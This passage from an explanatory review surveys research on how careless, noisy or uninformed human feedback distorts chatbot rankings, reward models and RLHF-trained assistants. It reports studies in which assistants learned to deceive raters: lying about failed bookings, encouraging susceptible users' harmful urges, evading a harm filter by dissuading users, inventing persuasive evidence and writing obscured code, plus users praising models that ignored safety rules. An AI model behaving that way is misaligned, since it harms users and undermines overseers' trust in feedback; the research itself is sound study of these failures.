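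Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by volunteers' votes, which makes it easy to measure how changing some votes affects the ranking. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 votes on 64 models and treated the ranking they produced as correct. They then replaced a share of the votes with random ones and checked where three models ranked.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
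|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of the votes were random, Llama-2-13b-chat rose five places, another model fell five and a third did not move. Llama-2-13b-chat had fallen two places at 5%, so these movements look like chance, as theory predicts when careless votes are spread evenly. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so a few changed votes could move them past models with similar scores. The 10% share of random votes is an assumption, as Zhao and colleagues say they have no way to estimate how many real votes are careless.

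Finding and deleting the careless votes would be difficult, because honest people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification, but their agreement was only slightly above chance on most of the qualities they judged and below chance on some. The researchers suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are good. This works only for people who vote often. Deliberate votes for a favoured model can distort the rankings more than random votes.

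Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, removed votes instead of altering them. They estimated how much each vote contributed to one model's lead over another, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. Deleting 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. In both votes, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. The Bradley-Terry formula used for the ranking gives such upsets great weight.

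The analysis searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly change nothing. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, so their order mattered little. Rankings that don't rely on human volunteers are also fragile. Deleting 9 of 49,938 verdicts by an AI judge changed the top model, and deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in a basketball ranking.

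MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, had the most robust ranking. Changing its top model took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions may both have helped. But MT-bench covers only six models, and a short list probably has fewer near-ties, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of expertise alone.

A change in rank can sound more serious than it is. Researchers have to train models on bad votes to learn whether those votes produce a worse assistant.

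### Training on wrong labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used a language model with 770 million parameters, very small by today's standards, to summarise Reddit posts in one test and hold conversations in another. They treated a larger model's scores as the true measure of quality. The small model wrote pairs of answers, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better, then reversed a chosen share of the labels. They trained the small model on these labelled pairs, using a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and counted how often its new answers beat its old ones.

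When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little when 45% of labels were wrong, but it made the model worse at 50%, when the labels contained no information.

A careless rater picks the right answer half the time by luck, so if everyone else is always right, 60% careless votes produce 30% wrong labels. In practice, attentive raters also make mistakes, so fewer careless votes produce the same share of wrong labels. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong. If attentive raters err 25% of the time, 40% careless votes bring the total to 35% wrong labels, and 60% careless votes bring it to 40%, where the losses become steep.

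*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) directly tests the effect of random labels. A reward model trained on the original labels had an average accuracy of 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether such models prefer the better of two answers. Accuracy fell to 75.7% when half the labels were random and to 53.2%, close to guessing, when all of them were. Accuracy on safety comparisons fell unusually little when many labels were random, probably because the difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one is often obvious.

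Careless ratings can distort a reward model's scores while barely reducing its accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. With 10% of pairs swapped, the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank quickly, halving with 16% of pairs swapped in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. These rates are equivalent to about 33% and 65% of votes being careless, if careless raters choose at random.

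These results roughly match theory. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap should halve when 15% of labels are swapped if the preference is 95%, and when 25% are swapped if the preference is nearly even. The smaller model's result falls within that range, and the larger model did better than the formula predicts.

As Wu swapped more labels, the correlation between the smaller model's scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Such errors make a reward model less accurate, and can also leave it dependent on a crude cue, such as length, that survives when subtler evidence of quality is lost.

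Wu tested how swapped labels affect an assistant's answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, one reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and a second, trained on unswapped labels, scored the selected answer. Selection improved the answers less as the share of swapped labels in the first reward model's training data grew, and at 50% the selected answers were no better than random ones. Even at 50%, the first reward model gave its selected answers higher scores when it had more to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think that the answers were improving.

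The unswapped labels were far from perfect. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy. If all of those labels were wrong, a perfect judge would agree with only 61% of the dataset, so a reward model with modest accuracy on it could be good or mediocre. Some of the noise must be honest disagreement, though, and this kind of estimate can't separate disagreement from error.

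### Errors on close calls

Real rating mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, and a hurried rater is more likely to misjudge two similar answers than to miss an obvious difference. The experiments give mixed evidence on whether this uneven spread makes errors more harmful.

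Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score and, in a separate run, on the 30% with the largest. Reversing the pairs with the largest gaps left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, reversing the closest pairs flipped 40% of preferences, almost as many as reversing half of all pairs at random. Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as the same number of errors spread evenly. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Wu reversed every label among the closest pairs, whereas a rater who can't tell two answers apart will still choose the better one about half the time.

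Where errors occur also determines whether a developer can filter them out. Gao and colleagues discarded pairs in which the two answers had similar scores. When errors clustered on these close comparisons, filtering produced a better model, even though it removed more than half the data at one setting. It did not help when errors were spread evenly, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate. Careless votes produce evenly spread errors if people are equally careless on every question. The filter also used the scores that defined the correct answers in the experiment, which a real developer could only estimate. Making the model stay closer to its original behaviour did not help, and sometimes made the results worse.

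### Comments in the style of users and reviewers

A written comment can give a model more information than a vote, but ordinary users' comments are often vague. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, compared training on vague comments with training on more professional ones. They gave a model mathematics problems together with comments on earlier answers, and it learned to write the kind of answer that had received each comment. After training, they put a favourable comment before each new problem so that the model would write an answer that deserved it. This method uses no reward score.

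The model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 27.0% before training. It rose to 32.8% after training with user-style comments and to 35.3% with comments in the style of a professional reviewer. A typical user-style comment began, "That looks right to me, concise and easy to follow." The reviewer-style comments were more precise about the reasoning.

An AI model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the user's and the reviewer's comments in a single reply, as two versions of the same assessment. The comparison therefore tests a casual style of writing more than a lack of knowledge. GPT-5-nano can often distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, but a real user who is bad at mathematics may praise a wrong one. The researchers also used known solutions, which real users' comments would not provide, to select one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem for the first stage of training.

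The reviewer's 2.5-point advantage comes from one comparison on one model, and halving the training batch size changed accuracy by almost as much. Still, the experiment suggests that casual comments can be useful when the commenter knows what a good answer looks like.

### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

All these experiments used fixed votes or comments, so the AI could not influence the people giving them. A deployed assistant can change how users feel about its answers, and training may teach it to do so. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this process.

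One AI model wrote thousands of starting scenarios for conversations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, played the assistant. Other AI models played the users and rated the assistant's replies. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, trained the assistant on them with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

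The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged. In the second, users asked the assistant to book something but could not see that the booking tool had failed. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful and asked for advice. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and preferred an assistant that agreed.

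The assistant learned harmful behaviour in all four within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, left out the risks of harmful choices and endorsed extreme political views. It also lied to users by saying that failed bookings had succeeded. These users gave it good ratings because they had no way to check the claim, much as a non-programmer might approve of a faulty backup script.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so they reduced the share of susceptible users. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving appropriate advice to the other 98%.

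The assistant could tell susceptible users from sensible ones, so ratings from the sensible users did not correct how it treated the susceptible ones. Each conversation began with some background about the user, which for susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The assistant could earn the most approval by treating the two groups differently. According to the researchers, differences in the background unrelated to gullibility worked too. Training on ratings from hired raters is somewhat less exposed to this problem, since the assistant usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

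The damage was also hard to notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change, even in assistants trained only on feedback from susceptible users. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference, because they measure general behavior and the model generally behaved well.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add ordinary safety examples from public datasets to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour barely declined. But its scores on the standard tests improved, which could give a developer false confidence.

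The second remedy used another AI model to remove conversations in which the assistant had behaved badly, whatever the user thought of them. The researchers tried several versions, including one with written principles, one with a five-point harm scale, and one that turned the rejected conversations into examples of what not to do. These often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings. The assistant instead began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to flag this behaviour.

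The researchers saw similar increases in harmful behaviour when they trained Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to Llama, although all these models are small and old by current standards.

The larger uncertainty is how many users would reward harmful encouragement. The researchers decided in advance which simulated users would, so the experiment shows only what training can do with such people. They call the third setting unrealistic because its users enjoyed the harmful activity and then rated the assistant more highly. They did not test real people, partly because encouraging an assistant to manipulate them would raise ethical problems.

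The simulation also gave approval more influence than usual. The assistant trained on conversations in which bad behaviour was rewarded, and in most runs it learned only from users' approval. Developers can give approval a much smaller role, as Meta did when it combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Every simulated user also supplied a rating, whereas real users rarely vote. If 2% of users were susceptible and gave one heart per thousand messages, a million messages from all users would yield only about 20 hearts from susceptible people. That may be too few to teach an assistant to single them out, unless people who depend on a chatbot vote far more than everyone else. Finding out whether they do would require logs of real use.

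## Controlled experiments on raters' time, effort and knowledge

Researchers choose how gullible simulated users are, so simulations can't show how well real people judge answers. To measure that, researchers have to show people answers whose quality is already known, or compare their judgments with those of people who know more. Most participants in these experiments were paid.

### Three minutes for a long passage

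Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired people to judge, under time limits, answers that a model gave before and after reinforcement learning. In the first task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which option was right and could consult the passage. In the second task, ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem. They could write tests and run the program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

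People with no time limit had determined the correct answers. Three to five of them had decided the answer to each question about a passage, and others had written an average of 34 tests for each programming problem.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model built from earlier judgements of such arguments and once with a reward model built from volunteers' votes on Chatbot Arena. They had noticed that students usually tried only two or three simple tests on a program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Training changed people's verdicts but barely changed how often the models were right.

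| | Passages, reward from earlier judgements | Passages, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first column, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They must also have started rejecting more correct answers, since errors rose by almost 16 points but approval rose by only 6.

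The judges still made an effort after the models were trained. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the model trained on the reading task argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The model trained on the programming task wrote more tangled code, which the students could not easily follow. They relied on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

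These were small models from 2023, and their training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. Training with these flaws could hardly teach a model to answer correctly, though it could still teach it to sound convincing.

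Chandna and colleagues repeated the training based on Arena votes with complete passages, a newer model and some reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the other two training runs or the human judging, so it is unknown whether the corrected model's remaining errors would fool people. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, because the code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions. Its limit on program length may also have encouraged dense programs.

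All this makes the experiment poor evidence of what well-run RLHF does to a model. It is better evidence about raters, because real people approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers about passages, whatever had made those answers persuasive. The reward model's flaw, that it never sees the passage, also has a counterpart in ordinary use, when someone asks for a summary of a contract and rates it without opening the contract.

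More time would probably have helped the readers, since the average passage had about 3,700 words, which takes most adults about a quarter of an hour to read. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Extra time might have helped the students less, because the model was rewarded for passing simple tests and the students mostly wrote simple tests. They needed harder ones, which take skill as well as time to write.

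### Confident wording

Paid raters also overlook errors in short, everyday texts. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo hired crowd workers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, and another marked specific kinds of error. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score the most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source did.

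In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write assertively or cautiously and hid this instruction from the crowd workers who rated the texts. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowd workers found too few factual errors and missed more in assertive texts. They thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written with no instruction about tone. The researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, although good texts may simply sound more assured.

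Inattention doesn't explain much of this. As a check, the researchers included answers to a different question, and raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time. The raters also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although they were supposed to judge facts regardless of the question. Once people decide that an answer is bad, they seem to find other faults in it too. Similarly, they may overlook faults in an answer that makes a good first impression.

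The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are an imperfect standard of truth, and models in 2023 made cruder mistakes than current ones. Still, some of the errors that raters missed took no expertise to catch. Anyone with time and patience can catch a summary that misstates an article by comparing the two. A false claim in a repair guide is harder to catch, because the rater has to know the fact or look it up.

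### Errors that take knowledge to see

Rereading an answer does not help people notice what it left out unless they already know what should be there. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), physicians reviewed chatbots' answers for people with type 2 diabetes. One answer correctly named two causes of high morning blood sugar, but a physician objected that it did not suggest checking blood sugar at 3 a.m., which helps to tell the two apart. Most patients would have found nothing wrong with it.

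Experts sometimes prefer the same answers as beginners. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level read physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to the same 70 real requests for advice on drug treatment. They preferred the physicians' answers in 69, 68 and 70 cases respectively. The expert found false information in 56% of ChatGPT's answers, the beginner in 46% and the advanced evaluator in 33%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the evaluators scored 0.94 for preferences but 0.49 for which answers contained false information. Each case received only one verdict per level, so the differences between levels may reflect the individual evaluators as much as their training.

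A beginner can therefore choose the same answer as an expert while missing errors that the expert sees. This works when one answer is better in most respects, as the physicians' answers evidently were. But reward models are often trained on pairs of answers from the same assistant, which tend to have a similar tone and layout. The main difference between them may then be an error that only an expert would notice.

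Patients can sometimes tell where a chatbot is weak. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. For educational replies, about 22% of the panel's ratings were "not" or "slightly" trustworthy, both for the chatbot and for physicians. For replies about medical decisions, the figure was 49% for the chatbot and 7% for physicians.

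In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people judged medical advice from a chatbot, some of it wrong. Between 62% and 87% of them accepted each piece of accurate advice. As many as 77% rejected one piece of wrong advice, but only 42% rejected wrong advice about chest pain, while 27% accepted it and the rest were neutral. A majority vote that left out the neutral answers would still have rejected the chest pain advice, by 48 to 31. But the researchers asked directly whether the advice was accurate, a question users don't get with a thumbs-up button. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten Italian patients found every answer trustworthy, although experts' accuracy scores varied between topics.

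*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) found mistaken beliefs shared by many people in urban India. Several participants thought a consultation had little value unless it ended in a prescription, and one called antibiotics "a guarantee". People with more education tended to prefer a chatbot named Verity, while people with less education tended to prefer one named Max. The difference was 0.78 standard deviations, close to the conventional threshold for a large effect. An assistant trained on one group's votes could differ considerably from one trained on the other's.

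Laypeople may also value something that experts overlook. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, young people rated ChatGPT's answers as more relevant and useful than health professionals' answers, while professionals' ratings showed no significant difference. The young people may have misjudged the quality of the advice, but they are the best judges of whether it felt relevant to them.

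Knowledge does not always make raters stricter. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in inflammatory bowel disease rated answers about it, some from ChatGPT and some from humans, an average of 4.32 out of 5. Other clinicians' average was 3.95. Raters who cannot tell whether a treatment is right may choose a middling score, whereas specialists can recognise that it is right and score it accordingly.

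The relation between expert and lay ratings may depend on the model. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same medical answers. Laypeople found the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate harder to understand, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate. With so few raters, this difference may be due to chance. If it is real, training on lay feedback could make Gemini more accurate and ChatGPT less accurate.

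### Better work, lower ratings

People can do better work with an assistant that they like less. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) paid 297 people in the United States to write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half had to plan before the assistant wrote a draft. They filled in fields for their message, reader and aim, then chose among suggested ways to structure and argue the brief. The others had an ordinary chat window beside a document, which everyone used for the second brief.

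The planners' first briefs scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the others', and their second briefs scored 0.21 higher. The first difference means that a randomly chosen planner would outscore a randomly chosen non-planner about 58% of the time. Yet the planners rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and found the first task more demanding.

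The effects on quality are small, and the researchers did not preregister the study by publicly committing to an analysis in advance, which leaves more room for choosing a method that happens to show an effect. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, scored the briefs, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's on the 107 briefs used for comparison. The human raters' scores showed a larger advantage for planning than GPT-5.4's, but the raters read the briefs with the original formatting, and planners had used more headings. Planners also spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others. Adjusting for time did not change the result, though this can't completely separate the effect of good planning from that of extra work.

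The planners gave low ratings to a version that had taken them 11 minutes longer to use. Each of them had used only one version, so they could not have known that the extra effort led to better briefs, and more time or better knowledge of office policy would not have helped them find out. Their ratings were not exactly a mistake, but a developer who chose between the two versions by helpfulness ratings would have picked the one that produced worse briefs.

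People also give lower ratings to an assistant that keeps its position when they disagree. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 paid participants discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and the fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test, a user repeatedly pressed the model to change its answers to factual questions. At the end, 82% of the accuracy-first version's answers were still correct, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions and 9% for the strongly agreeable version.

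On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. They rated the agreeable versions no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with people a good deal. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the same four versions, and there was no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails.

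The policy questions had no correct answers, so nobody in this experiment preferred a falsehood to the truth. As Naveed and Fain point out, people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its disagreement. If so, a developer could keep the accuracy and change the tone. If people dislike disagreement itself, giving them more time to think is unlikely to help much.

### Choices that raters do not recognise

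Wu tested how firmly raters hold the preferences they record. Fifty paid raters chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice on a second page. In a fifth of the trials, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The raters failed to notice the switch in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never noticed one.

One rater had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title, "morning star", to the planet Venus. The second page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

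The second page did not show both answers, so some raters may have trusted it over their own memory, or suspected a mistake and said nothing. About 40% of raters showed at least some awareness of the switches. The experiment therefore does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary. But raters' explanations for answers they had rejected were as long as their genuine explanations and took as much time to write, so asking raters to explain a choice is a weak test of whether they had a reason for it. Their choices also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

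These choices resemble the contradictory scores in PRISM. Expertise might give raters firmer views when one answer contains an error, but when two answers are about equally good, knowing more may not help raters choose, and they still have to pick one.

### Experts who disagree

Experts also disagree with one another, so ignorance can't be the whole problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists each rated 360 answers by AI models to invented messages about mental health problems, scoring every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. They had detailed written scales and first spent 90 minutes practising with them and discussing their differences.

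The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Scores vary partly because answers differ in quality and partly because raters differ, and the ICC estimates the share of the variation that comes from the answers. An ICC of 1 means that raters always give the same score, while an ICC near 0 means that one rater's score is almost no guide to the answer's quality. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

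The psychiatrists' ICC was highest for active listening, at 0.295. It was 0.087 for boundaries, a measure of how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI model, so only about 9% of the variation in boundary scores came from differences between the answers. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores would raise the reliability for boundaries to only 0.223.

Interviews helped explain the gap. One psychiatrist gave a high score for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2. Another was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. The three also disagreed more about answers to people with suicidal thoughts than about those on attention deficit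 hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where there is usually less danger.

The low ICC somewhat exaggerates the problem for training. It counts differences in raters' strictness as disagreement, but these cancel out when comparing two answers scored by the same rater. The boundary scores are still a problem, because a rater who gives nearly every answer a 2 shows almost no preferences between answers.

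A written rule could have settled whether an answer must say that it comes from an AI. The scores would then have matched, but whoever wrote the rule would have decided what good care looks like. Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists hold different and legitimate clinical philosophies, and that averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds. Three raters are too few to show how common such differences are. Clinicians have less room to differ in this way on other medical questions, such as whether a dose is lethal.

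### From paid raters to ordinary users

Many of the paid raters had an incentive to rate carefully. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and Hosking and colleagues accepted only crowd workers with a perfect approval record. Users earn nothing for a careful vote, so someone who taps a button in passing probably misses at least as many errors as a contractor who has three minutes and can earn a bonus.

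Payment did not guarantee effort, however. The best briefs in Kewenig and colleagues' experiment earned a bonus, but 37% of the former planners and 44% of the non-planners pasted the task's wording into the chat as a prompt for their second brief. Three days later, fewer than half of the non-planners who answered a follow-up survey could name the topic of their first brief. People writing for their own employer may well take more care.

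Users may also find out later whether an answer worked. For example, someone with a faulty backup script will eventually look for a photo and find it missing, but a thumbs-up given when the script first ran won't reflect that.

The experiments may understate how much users' lack of knowledge matters, because people often ask an assistant about things they don't understand. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues knew Python and still approved 48% of the wrong programs that the model wrote after training. Someone who asks for a script because they can't program is unlikely to write even the simple tests that the students tried.

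The experiments on helpfulness and disagreement are closer to ordinary use, since participants rated their own conversations. But the participants worked on set topics for a short time, in English and in the United States. The patients who judged medical advice also resemble users, although they were reading a description of chest pain rather than experiencing it.

None of these experiments measures non-response bias, because the researchers asked every participant for a verdict. Feedback from real users could be more accurate than the participants' verdicts if the people who notice errors are the ones who press thumbs-down, and less accurate if those people close the app instead.

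## What logs from deployed assistants show

Users of deployed assistants mostly ignore the feedback buttons, but they do correct the assistant, complain to it and occasionally thank it. Researchers have tried to turn these remarks into training data, with mixed success.

### How often users vote

Few published figures show how often users give feedback, and few of those come from the companies behind the most popular assistants. The highest rate comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022 as a research project. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) covers 227,000 conversations with users who agreed to share their data. In this dataset, 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 19% of conversations contained one. But users voted on only about 5% of the chatbot's messages, with slightly more thumbs up than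 down.

Software developers rarely voted on responses from Cider Chat, an assistant built for them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that 372 users had about 6,300 conversations with it in nine weeks. They voted on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). Even if each of these conversations had a different user, about two-thirds of the developers never voted. Meta AI users give one heart per thousand messages.

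These rates differ about fiftyfold, but they don't measure quite the same thing. BlenderBot's visitors had come to try an experimental chatbot, and people who agree to share their data may also be keener to rate. The developers, by contrast, had code to finish. A heart records only approval. A rate also depends on whether it counts users or messages. "A third of our users give feedback" and "users rate one message in twenty" could both describe BlenderBot 3.

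Even at the lowest voting rate, a large service can collect plenty of votes, but they may come from unusual people or unusual moments. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a chatbot that showed users a menu of reasons when they gave a thumbs-down. In the later data, about 86% of thumbs-down were for nonsensical or off-topic messages. Anyone can spot such failures, and current assistants rarely produce them. An error that takes knowledge to notice would probably not have prompted a vote.

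### Volunteers are not a cross-section of users

More is known about who takes part in volunteer projects. OpenAssistant recruited more than 13,500 volunteers to write and rate conversations for an open assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that contributors had a median age of 26 and about 89% identified as male. The most active volunteers contributed far more than the rest, so the data reflects their tastes more heavily.

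Aya, a project to collect training examples in 65 languages, had a similar imbalance. About 3,000 people in 119 countries took part, but *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that many contributed only one or two examples. In some languages, one or two people made most of the contributions. The number of volunteers can therefore greatly overstate how many people's judgement a model learns from.

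Neither project shows who gives thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in a commercial assistant. Volunteering to spend an evening improving an AI model takes more interest than tapping a button. But the same imbalance is likely wherever taking part is optional, and a company that keeps only the ratings may not notice it.

### Complaints are common and praise is rare

Users complain to an assistant in their messages far more often than they press a feedback button. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. WildChat's users got free access in return for sharing their logs. An AI model judged that 17% of users' next messages contained negative feedback, 1% positive feedback and 82% neither. The researchers checked 200 exchanges by hand and found that most of the neutral messages were new requests.

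In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found much more feedback. They read whole conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of chats from the site where visitors vote on rival models, and labelled every user message after the first.

| User's message | LMSYS messages with feedback | WildChat messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
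| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

For WildChat, that comes to 92% of messages, compared with 18% in Peng and colleagues' sample. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request or a request for missing information as negative feedback, so "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative. Peng and colleagues treat a message as neutral unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Liu and colleagues also used only 34 WildChat conversations, many of them long, and took their LMSYS conversations from an earlier project that had already found feedback in them.

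The rise from turn to turn may also occur because people who get what they want tend to leave, so the conversations that reach a fifth message are the ones where something still needed fixing.

Praise is rare in both studies, and it can be misleading. Liu and colleagues compared requests that led to praise, requests that led to complaints and random requests, using 1,000 of each from both collections. An automatic toxicity score was slightly higher for the requests that led to praise. The researchers read some of these requests and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers came from attempts to persuade the model to ignore its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewards praised answers would reward some of these too.

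Refusals explain few of the complaints. They made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Most complaints seem to be about inadequate answers rather than refusals.

Liu and colleagues had to use GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in so many conversations, and it did this poorly. On the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. It was right 42% of the time about whether a message contained feedback, so answering "yes" every time would have done better. It scored 55% when it also had to distinguish praise from complaints. The two scores presumably come from separate runs, because the same answers couldn't score higher on the harder task. The comparison of toxicity depends on this detector, which is a reason to treat the small differences with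 caution.

### Training on complaints

A complaint contains more information than a thumbs-down because it often explains what was wrong. Liu and colleagues tested whether this extra information helps. They used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, to write new answers to requests where users had complained about the original answer. In one version they gave it only the request, and in another they also gave it the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of the new answers.

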